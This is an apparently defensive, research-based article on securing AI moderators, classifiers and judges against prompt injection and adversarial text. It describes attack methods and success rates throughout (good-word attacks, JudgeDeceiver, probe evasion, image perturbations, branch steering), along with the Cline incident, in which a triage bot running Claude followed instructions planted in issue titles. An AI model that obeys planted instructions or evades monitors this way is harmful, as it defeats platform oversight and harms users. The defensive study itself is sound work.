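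Price also matters, because a moderator reads enormous numbers of short texts. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap, fast model meant for repetitive work. It largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on another of Gray Swan's tests. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical programs, which a text moderator doesn't do. Even so, a platform should look up the attack success rates for the model it can afford to run on every post, because the headline figures are usually for a more expensive one.

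### Hijacked agents and wrong verdicts

The benchmarks mostly measure action hijacking, and none of these rates measures how often a moderator reaches a wrong verdict. The daily total of 2,000 illustrates a 0.2% rate at scale, but nobody has shown that a moderator built on Opus 5 would have that rate.

The true figure for a moderator could be lower, because its job is narrower than an agent's, or much higher, because a request to allow a post looks less like an attack than a request to steal a file. AI judges, which score or compare texts, do work closer to moderation, and attacks on them often succeed in experiments.

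Defences against hijacking may not transfer from one task to another. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on many kinds of task, with attacks that included planted adverts and false error messages, and found that defences that worked on some tasks failed on others. An automated attacker rewrote each failed attempt, making the planted text subtler if a defence had detected it and more forceful if the model had ignored it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all remained vulnerable.

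The hardest case was one in which the attacker's task matched the user's. If a user asks a model to answer a question from a web page, an attacker who wants the answer to be wrong can plant a false answer on the page instead of a different task. Geng and colleagues say that the attack then reduces to disinformation, which many existing defences can't stop.

In verdict manipulation, the platform nearly always asks whether an ad is allowed, and the advertiser wants the model to answer that question with "yes". A model with perfect instruction-hierarchy training would refuse an ad's instruction to write a poem or approve the ad. But it would still have to decide whether to believe the ad's claim that a doctor had checked every statement in it.

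To measure that, a platform needs items whose correct verdicts it already knows. It can add false claims to the bad items, let an adaptive attacker revise those claims, and count how many of the items the moderator allows. It should also add true claims to good items and count how many the moderator now blocks, because a model trained to distrust everything would have a very low attack success rate.

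## Narrow classifiers, attack detectors and panels of models

Another way to stop a moderator from following instructions in the items it reviews is to use a narrow classifier, which can't follow instructions at all. Platforms have used such classifiers for decades, and many still run them alongside language models because they cost far less. Prompt injection doesn't work on classifiers, but an attacker can still beat them by finding wording that they score as harmless.

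### From fingerprints to good words

Hash-matching is the extreme case, because nothing the poster says about a file affects the match. An ordinary cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so changing one pixel avoids a match. Perceptual hashes give similar fingerprints to images that look alike, so they can catch resized or recompressed copies. A looser match catches more altered copies but also more innocent files, and an attacker can keep altering a file until it no longer matches.

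To judge new items, a system has to generalise from examples. A basic spam filter learns a weight for each word from messages that people have labelled, then adds up the weights of the words in a new message:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the word's weight, and b is a constant. The filter blocks any message that scores above zero. A command addressed to the filter affects the score only through the weights of its words. But words that are common in honest mail have negative weights, and a spammer can add those. If his message scores 5 and each added word subtracts 0.2, then 26 of them will move it across the decision boundary, the line between blocked and allowed messages.

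Dalvi and colleagues analysed this contest in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In their model, every change has a drawback for the spammer, who makes changes only if the benefit of getting through outweighs the drawbacks. The filter's designer works out which changes would be worthwhile for the spammer and adjusts the filter to account for them. In their experiments the adjusted filter did much better than an ordinary one, but they assumed that each side knew how the other worked.

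Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer could get half of the blocked messages past either of two types of filter by adding 150 words or fewer, chosen without any feedback. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones got through, 30 words were enough.

A false self-description can work the same way. If honest posts in the training data often included the words "shared to condemn", the classifier will have learned to subtract points for them, and anyone can add the phrase. The classifier doesn't check whether the claim is true, but the verdict is as wrong as if it had been deceived. Facts that the poster can't rewrite, such as an account's age or a sender's domain, are more useful. If the classifier adds them to the same sum, a few good words may not be enough to change the verdict.

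### What a narrow classifier can't take into account

Piet and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2023 with Jatmo. They took a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions and trained it on a single task, using example answers written by an ordinary chat model. The best attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against Jatmo models, compared with 87% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those attacks tried to make the model abandon its task, not to make it reach a wrong verdict.

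The platform can't give a narrow classifier instructions either. If Meta changes an exception in its hate speech policy, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, while a general language model can read the new wording the same day. Reddit's volunteer moderators write separate rules for each community, and few communities have thousands of labelled posts to train on. A filter that only counts words also can't tell a post quoting a slur from one using it if both contain the same words in a different order. A larger classifier can, but how well it does so depends on its training examples.

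Leaving out context can also make a classifier easier to attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested classifiers that stop Claude helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An older system checked the answers without the questions, and attackers beat it by getting Claude to use coded language that looked innocent by itself. A classifier that read each answer together with its question had less than half as many serious failures per attempt, at one and a half times the cost. (The comparison is rough, since testers found only two such failures in the newer system.)

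### Classifiers that read a larger model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that can draw on some of a large model's understanding by reading its hidden states, also called activations. The large model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Ye and colleagues used probes to study roles, but AI companies also use them to catch dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

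The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a learned set of weights and averages the results over the whole text. It has the same weakness as the spam filter, because harmless text pulls the average down. When the researchers put attacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary code, this probe missed 99.1% of the attacks. The probe they chose takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

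| Test | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The chosen probe matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of these tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one attempt, without access to the probe's score, so a determined attacker might do better. Kramár and colleagues nonetheless call this test adaptive, and they acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

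Feedback helps an attacker here as much as it helped the spammer. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) asked GPT-5 to write high-stakes conversations that a probe would rate as low-stakes. GPT-5's success rate rose from 8% in the first batch to 64% in the later rounds. The sender of a phishing email wants a similar mistake from a triage system. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on a Llama model caught every evasion attack of two simple types, but only 65% of the attacks that the attacker had selected for their low probe scores.

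The strongest result comes from combining a probe with a separate classifier. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude and found one serious vulnerability, while the system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. However, an attack counted as serious only if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, whereas a scammer needs to get only one ad through. The classifiers could also check Claude's answer as it was generated, but a moderator has only the item itself to check.

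### Attacks on AI judges

AI judges, such as AI reviewers of scientific papers, do a job much closer to moderation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of these systems, including several in which researchers attacked the judges directly.

The JudgeDeceiver attack uses a model's internals to optimise text that makes the judge prefer the attacker's answer. Its average success rate ranged from 89% to 99% against four open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten text. Text optimised on a small Llama model worked 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4, so keeping those models' weights secret gave them little protection.

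Other attacks use inserted symbols instead of arguments. The symbols change how the tokenizer splits words. In one test, the safety classifier ShieldLM detected 71.9% of unsafe content without the symbols and 3.5% with them. Detection fell by only about 12% on average across ten judges, so ShieldLM was unusually vulnerable.

In another study, judges accepted nearly empty answers as correct, in some cases 80% of the time or more. They seemed to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the answer they were given. Verifiers trained on examples of this failure almost never repeated it, which is good evidence for training a model to do one job. But the researchers could also automatically generate new answers that triggered the failure, and a verifier may not resist tricks missing from its training.

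Attackers may also be able to influence the training. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's scores. A spam filter that learns from users' reports has a similar weakness, because spammers can file reports too.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested an attack that needs only the judge's answers. It keeps a pool of 50 texts, rewrites the most successful ones and repeats this for 20 generations, using 1,000 queries in all. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The success rate was 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus. A plain command worked 66.7% of the time on Gemma-3-4B and 32.4% on GPT-4, so the search made more difference on GPT-4.

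Maloyan then added defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Gemma-3-4B) | 73.8% |
| Content moderation filter | 67.5% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Perplexity check | 58.4% |
| Defences combined | 42.1% |
| Panel of 3 models | 39.4% |
| Panel of 5 models | 26.8% |
| Panel of 7 models | 19.3% |

A perplexity check measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, which helps detect optimised attacks because they often look like gibberish. It was the best single filter, but more than half of the attacks still worked. The margins of error are about six or seven points, so the order of the filters is uncertain, but the advantage of the larger panels is clear. The models are several generations old, and Al Masoud and colleagues list the same 73.8% as a 2025 result. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how a moderator built on a current model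 would perform.

### Judges that read images

Showing the moderator a picture of the item removes hidden text, but the picture itself can carry an attack. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed the colour values of unsafe images by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for people to notice. They calculated the changes using the internals of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average safety score the model gave the images rose from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100 under a short prompt, and from 11.2 to 54.9 under a detailed safety policy.

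Specialised training didn't prevent this in PerspectiveVision, a safety classifier trained from the open model LLaVA. When Wang and colleagues calculated the changes on LLaVA and gave the altered images to PerspectiveVision, its safety score rose from 26.5 to 60.7. Attackers may therefore be able to use a public model to prepare attacks on a moderator built from it, even if the platform keeps its own version private.

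The attack hardly transferred to GPT-5, though. GPT-5's image-quality scores rose by less than one point, so Wang and colleagues' description of this as deceiving the model seems overstated. Simple defences also helped at first. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack raised a quality score from 75.4 to 89.0, and randomly cropping the images lowered it to 79.9. But when the researchers allowed for cropping while calculating the changes to the images, the score returned to 87.8.

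### A detector is another moderator

Many platforms could put a detector in front of the moderator to screen items for attacks. But a detector also reads text by an unknown author and decides what happens to it, so it is itself a moderator, with a policy that forbids manipulation. If the detector is a language model, an item can contain instructions for it. If it is a narrow classifier, the attacker can search for wording that it classifies as safe. The attacker now has to fool both systems with the same text, which may be much harder or only slightly harder.

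JudgeDeceiver shows how an attacker can do both. Al Masoud and colleagues report that three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of its attacks. One detector gives a model the suspect text and a secret to repeat, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the secret. That should catch text that takes over the model completely, but an attack can change the verdict without stopping the model from repeating the secret. The other two detectors measured perplexity, and JudgeDeceiver optimises its text partly for low perplexity.

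A detector can also look excellent because the testers chose the wrong attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two ways of attacking a set of jailbreak defences. A genetic search beat one defence, a guard, in only 3% of attempts. Attacks written by a language model beat the same guard in about 19%, even though they typically tried 24 candidates for each forbidden request and the genetic search tried 720. Against a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse, the genetic search did better, succeeding in 75% of attempts compared with 7% for the attacks written by the language model.

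A detector can also look good because it raises many false alarms. The Llama probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* stopped every attack that began with a harmless preamble, but it also stopped every harmless input in the same format. An attacker may even want false alarms, for example to get an honest rival's listing blocked. When Blandfort and Graham asked GPT-5 to write ordinary conversations that a probe would rate as high-stakes, GPT-5's success rate rose from 20% to 88%.

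### Three votes and shared mistakes

A panel asks several models for a verdict and takes the majority. Suppose each of three models wrongly allows a bad item with probability q, and their errors are independent. The panel fails if exactly two models fail, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), or if all three do, which has probability q³. Together these give

F = 3q² − 2q³

If each model fails 10% of the time, the panel fails 2.8% of the time. If each fails more than half the time, the panel does worse than a single model, because the majority is usually wrong.

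But models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

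A simple way to include shared errors is to suppose that all three models respond identically to a fraction ρ of items and independently to the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then ρ, and the panel's failure rate becomes

F = ρq + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³)

With Kohli's figure for ρ, this gives:

| Each model's failure rate | Panel, independent errors | Panel, correlation of 0.39 |
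|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 37.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 62.9% |

The panel still helps when its members are good, but far less than it would if their errors were independent. For models that fail 1% of the time, shared errors make the panel's failure rate about 14 times as high. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more similar models can never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

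Kohli measured ordinary errors, but an attacker looks for items that fool most of the panel, such as the 51 that all nine models got wrong. If he can test items on the whole panel, the correlation between the models' errors on the items he submits may be much higher than 0.39.

The attack success rate fell from 73.8% for Gemma-3-4B alone to 19.3% for a panel of seven models. Independent errors alone can't explain this improvement, because a majority vote of three independent models that each failed as often as Gemma-3-4B would fail about 83% of the time. Maloyan attributes the improvement to differences between the models, since text tuned to one open model worked on another only 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. In preliminary experiments, panels from a single model family helped much less. An attacker who tuned text against the whole panel could remove some of the mixed panels' advantage.

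A platform could instead allow an item only if all three models approve it. If each model misses 10% of bad items and their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad items would pass, but shared errors raise that to 4.0%. The rule also hurts honest users, because if each model wrongly blocks 5% of good items, the panel would block about 11% of them at the same correlation. Sending split votes to a person avoids some of those wrongful blocks, but the person would never see the errors that all three models make together. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

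Adding a panel member that examines different evidence is more useful than adding another chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less on attack scores than two separate classifiers did, and that pairing the probe with the larger classifier worked better than pairing the two classifiers. Microsoft's triage agent goes further when it opens a suspicious link in a safe environment. A phisher can write an email that fools every language model on a panel, but the link still has to lead to the phishing page, which the agent can examine.

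## Limiting the harm a deceived moderator can do

Whichever of these models, classifiers or panels a platform uses, someone will probably write an item that fools it. The resulting harm depends partly on what else the moderator can do. A triage bot at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, could do far more than its job required.

### The triage bot at Cline

Cline develops its assistant in public on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users report bugs by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, the company added a bot that used Claude to sort and answer these reports. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue. The bot could run shell commands, so it could start almost any program on its machine. The software copied each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt.

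A title could therefore contain instructions. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan reports that when he tried this on a copy of Cline's project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed software of his choosing in every test.

The bot had no permission to change Cline's code. But it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The cache stored files so that automated jobs didn't have to download them again. An attacker who controlled the bot could replace files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. The attacker's code would then run inside that job and could steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The same credentials worked for ordinary releases, and Cline had about five million installs.

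Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, without a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry developers use to install Cline's command-line program. Two days later it told Khan that the old tokens no longer worked. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program.

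Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. OpenClaw is not malicious, but the intruder could have used the same token to deliver malware. Cline found no sign that the intruder had reached user data or altered the editor extensions.

Nobody has shown publicly that this person got the token through an issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he describes the triage bot only as the most obvious way in. The AI Incident Database also describes the attacker only as having "reportedly" used prompt injection.

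Removing the bot's shell access would have closed this route. Khan recommends letting such a bot read files and make the few GitHub calls it needs, and nothing else. A stricter design would have the model return one label from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "feature request", and have ordinary software attach it to the issue. A malicious title could still cause an issue to be mislabeled, but it couldn't start a program. However, this bot couldn't write replies, which was part of its purpose.

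Cline could also have protected the release job without changing the bot. Cline has since stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, and it no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. Either change would have helped even if an attacker had full control of Claude.

### Two models and a controller

The fixed list of labels is a simple case of a more general design. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

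If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2, without receiving the summary's text. Only the quarantined model processes the email, and it can't carry out commands the email contains.

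Willison allows one exception, for a quarantined model that sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can check that the output is exactly one of those categories and then pass it on safely. A moderator fits this exception well because its output can be a single word. The controller can act on that word directly, so the platform may not need a privileged model. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a more elaborate version for agents that approve or deny access requests, with several agents at different levels of clearance.

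Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. It also has a gap he had not noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though it never read the attacker's text.

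### What CaMeL guarantees

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system that closes this gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model when the program requires it.

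The interpreter also tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. An address extracted from the meeting notes carries the notes' tag, so a policy can block sending a private document to it or require the user's approval first.

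Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, whose co-authors include one of CaMeL's designers, define the guarantee exactly. Its first part is control-flow integrity. Let π be the program that the privileged model writes from trusted information, and let d be any untrusted data. Then

calls(π, d) ∈ Paths(π)

where calls(π, d) is the sequence of tools that the system uses and Paths(π) is the set of sequences that the program already allowed. The data can decide which of these paths the system takes, but can't add a new one. The second part is that every tool call must satisfy the policy. Both parts hold whatever words the attacker chooses.

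They depend on the user's request being honest and the interpreter working correctly. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a user can paste in a malicious request, and that CaMeL doesn't inspect its final output to the user. CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the visits learns the number. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that the current interpreter sometimes loses track of a value's dependence on untrusted data, so it may treat that value as clean.

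Connecting protected agents can undo their protection. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent read a database containing a planted command, and a second agent included the result in its instructions to a third. The third agent treated those instructions as coming from its user and emailed the data to an attacker, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. A moderation system has the same weakness if the moderator writes out its reasons and another agent reads them as instructions.

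Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, planted attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and never with the separate channels. The attacks were not especially hard to resist, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The protection also made the agents less useful, because a program written in advance can't respond to surprises. On a set of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered success rates by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

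CaMeL is not designed to stop "text-to-text attacks", which change what a model writes without changing which tools the system uses or where data goes. For example, a planted sentence could make the assistant summarise an email wrongly. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* notes that CaMeL may therefore not reject a phishing email, and leaves that responsibility with the user. This limits CaMeL's usefulness for a phishing triage agent, whose job is to reject such emails.

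### Steering a correct program

A moderator built on CaMeL would run a program something like this:

1. Ask the quarantined model whether the ad breaks the policy.
2. If the answer is "no", publish the ad.
3. If the answer is "yes", reject it.

The program includes both publishing and rejecting from the start. A scammer who gets the quarantined model to answer "no" only triggers a path that the platform wrote for honest advertisers, so control-flow integrity holds but the scam still runs. The policy on tool calls may not help either, because the platform wants to publish ads from people it doesn't trust, as long as they follow the rules.

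*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model writes a plan with many branches, and a quarantined model answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. In an attack the paper calls branch steering, an attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The agent sees it, takes the branch for closing cookie notices, and clicks through to the attacker's site.

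Foerster and colleagues tried to catch this by checking the screen against the page's code and by asking a second model. They then built attacks to expose the limits of each check, and they expect any such defence to be probabilistic. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) later narrowed the problem with COBRA, which fixes in advance what the agent may do on each branch. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content, which is most of a moderator's work.

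### Six patterns and a pile of CVs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent around it:

- An action selector turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results.
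- A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model with a restricted output, then combines the outputs.
- The dual-LLM pattern is Willison's.
- Code-then-execute has the model write a full program first, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation deletes the user's words once the system has turned them into, say, a database query, so that they can't affect the reply.

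One of their ten case studies is a system that ranks CVs and answers a recruiter's questions about them. They compare several designs, and a dishonest applicant can still manipulate each of them in some way.

| Design | What a dishonest CV can still do |
|---|---|
| One model reads all the CVs | Promote itself, discredit other applicants or otherwise change the answer |
| Software selects the CVs most similar to the job requirements | Promote itself by resembling the job advertisement |
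| The same, but a model summarises the selected CVs | Also plant instructions in the summary, if it gets selected |
| A separate model scores each CV, and software ranks the scores | Raise its own score |
| Separate models extract facts for a fixed summary template | Put false facts in the summary, such as extra years of experience |

The separate scoring models are an improvement. A hidden instruction to ignore everyone who worked at a certain company now reaches only the model reading that CV, which can't lower anyone else's score. The applicant can still push others down the list by raising his own score, but he can't target a particular rival.

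Beurer-Kellner and colleagues seem fairly relaxed about the remaining risk, since an applicant could also raise his rank by sending "a particularly good-looking resume". But if he claims ten years' experience in ordinary text, the recruiter can read the claim and ask about it at the interview. If hidden text raises his score, the recruiter sees a weak CV with a high score and no explanation. The comparison works even less well for adverts, because a scammer who wanted to get approval honestly would have to submit an advert that follows the rules, and so give up the scam.

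### One word of output

A moderator that can answer only "allow" or "block" can't send an email, run a program or write out a password. It could in theory reveal one bit of a secret per submission, if an attacker got it to allow his post only when that bit was a 1. Leaking a 128-bit key this way would take at least 128 posts. The platform can prevent this by giving the moderator no secrets, since it rarely needs any to judge a post.

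The platform can restrict the values V(p, x) can take, but the verdict still has to depend on the item x, so an attacker who wants only the word "allow" may get it.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) finds the same division in a mathematical model of agents. When an agent uses two models, the planner never sees untrusted content, so an injection can only corrupt an answer. Dongol counts an agent as secure if an attacker can learn no more from it with an injection than without one. By this definition, an agent can give a wrong answer and still be secure, as long as the answer leaks nothing. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every action also counts as secure.

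### Whose privileges should the moderator have?

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A stranger who emails you can't send messages from your account, so a model reading his email shouldn't be able to either.

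The rule would have stopped the attack on Cline's bot, because a stranger on GitHub is allowed to open an issue but not to run programs alongside Cline's release system. Rizwan similarly concludes that giving the bot a shell amounted to giving one to every GitHub user.

The rule's protection depends partly on when the agent loses its tools. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an agent is secure in the sense above if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one call. If the agent reads an email, then looks up a secret, and only then loses the ability to send, an injection in the email can act before that ability is gone.

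A moderator is a harder case because it judges the party whose text it reads. An advertiser has no right to approve his own advert, so if reading the advert reduces the moderator to the advertiser's privileges, the moderator can't approve it either. It could still reject the advert, because the advertiser is allowed to withdraw it. Under a strict reading of this rule, the platform would need someone else to make every approval.

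On a social network where posts appear immediately, the rule is easy to satisfy but achieves much less. Users are already allowed to publish posts and delete their own, so a moderator that can only leave a post up or take it down has no more power over it than its author. A manipulated moderator can still leave a hateful post up, which the author was allowed to do until someone found that it broke the rules.

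In phishing triage, however, the rule would forbid Microsoft's agent from closing false alarms, because the sender of an email has no right to close a security alert about it. The agent could still put the most likely threats first, but an analyst would have to close every report, which is the work the product was meant to spare them.

The rule therefore works well for powers a moderator doesn't need. For the verdict itself, a platform has to either accept some risk or bring in evidence and people the item's author doesn't control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, but acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people intended.

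### Sending items to people

The usual outside check is a human reviewer. Escalating only the items the model classifies with low confidence would miss those where an attacker has raised its confidence, so it is safer to base some escalations on facts the text can't change, such as how many people will see an advert, how old the account is, or the amount due on an invoice. For example, a post that will soon reach a million people could go to a reviewer whatever the model's verdict.

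Human attention is limited. A platform that escalated 5% of a million daily items, at two minutes each, would need about 208 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewers also get tired. Willison expects users who must approve every action to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A reviewer who has agreed with the model's last 300 decisions may not check the next one carefully.

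An attacker who has fooled the moderator may also fool a human reviewer who reads only the moderator's summary. The reviewer should see the item as the public will see it, along with any hidden text and the account's history, and preferably decide before learning the moderator's verdict.

An approval should also apply only to what the moderator checked. Dongol compares two assistants that need a user's permission to send a message. In the first, permission covers the next message, whatever it contains, so an injected command can make the assistant send private data. In the second, permission covers only the exact message the user saw, so the assistant refuses to send the injected one. An ad platform could similarly store a fingerprint of the advert and its landing page at the time of review, and require a new review if either changes. Otherwise, a scammer could get a harmless page approved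 and then replace it with a harmful one.

### Appeals

Appeals let people correct a verdict. Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to give users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. A platform can still use a model to sort complaints or suggest an answer. But if the staff approve whatever it suggests, they add little protection against someone who has learned to fool it.

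This right helps an honest seller whose listing was removed because a rival planted text in a review. It helps much less when the platform approves a bad item, because a scammer won't appeal the approval of his own advert. People who reported an item can also complain under Article 20 if the platform leaves it up, so some of these mistakes are reviewed. But somebody has to notice the item first, and a phishing email that the triage agent has closed might never be read by anyone else.

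### Waiting and undoing

A wrong verdict does less harm if it takes effect slowly or the platform can reverse it. *Kairos* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Most defences permit or refuse each action when the agent requests it, whereas *Kairos* groups actions into a transaction and decides at the end whether they take effect. A moderator could hide a post instead of deleting it, or show a new advertiser's first adverts to a few hundred people and wait for complaints before showing them to everyone.

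The delay is useful only if new evidence arrives during it. Customers who paid for glasses that never came may complain within weeks, but probably not within an hour. Delays also hurt honest users. News loses much of its value in a day, and a patient's urgent message to a clinic can't wait at all.

Reversing a decision also doesn't undo all of its effects. After Cline withdrew version 2.3.0, people who had installed that version still had OpenClaw on their computers until they removed it themselves. Similarly, by the time a platform takes down a false rumour, people have already read it.

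### Telling attackers less

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) studies models that choose from a fixed set of options, as a moderator does. Its adaptive attackers can try many texts on each item and use the model's probabilities for the options to pick the best one. A platform can make this harder by returning only the verdict. If a scammer's edit raises the model's probability of approving an advert from 10% to 30%, he still sees a rejection and doesn't learn that the edit helped.

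Slower answers also help. Maloyan's search attack on AI judges used 20 rounds of 50 attempts. If the judge answers immediately, the search might take minutes. If it answers once a day, the search takes about 20 days, which gives the platform time to notice 1,000 similar submissions. But Yang and colleagues needed only three queries for their disguised messages, so a delay of a few days wouldn't have protected the moderators they tested.

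Failed attempts can also be a warning. David C advises companies to log enough to spot them, since an attacker will probably have to refine his attack before it works. A run of rejected adverts that differ only in their claims about themselves is a fairly clear sign of this, though an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act limits how much a platform can withhold about its moderation decisions. When a platform restricts a user's content, it must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform doesn't have to explain its decisions to spammers. It must still give reasons to a user whose satire it removed, and to one who falsely presented a post as satire.

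### Random audits

A random audit sends some items to human reviewers, whatever the moderator decided. The selection doesn't depend on the text, so an attacker can't word an item to keep it out of the sample. The platform has to select items using random numbers that outsiders can't predict. If it instead applied a public formula to the text, an attacker could change a few words until the formula skipped the item.

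If the platform audits a share a of all items, and an attacker submits n copies of a bad item, the chance of auditing at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^n

With a = 1%, this gives:

| Copies | Chance of auditing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

If a spammer has to post 500 copies to make money, a reviewer will almost certainly see at least one of them. Even if reviewers recognise only 80% of the bad items they see, they have a 98.2% chance of catching at least one of the 500.

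The platform then has to find the other 499. That is simple if they are exact copies or come from one account, but much harder if the attacker has reworded each one with a language model and spread them over 500 accounts.

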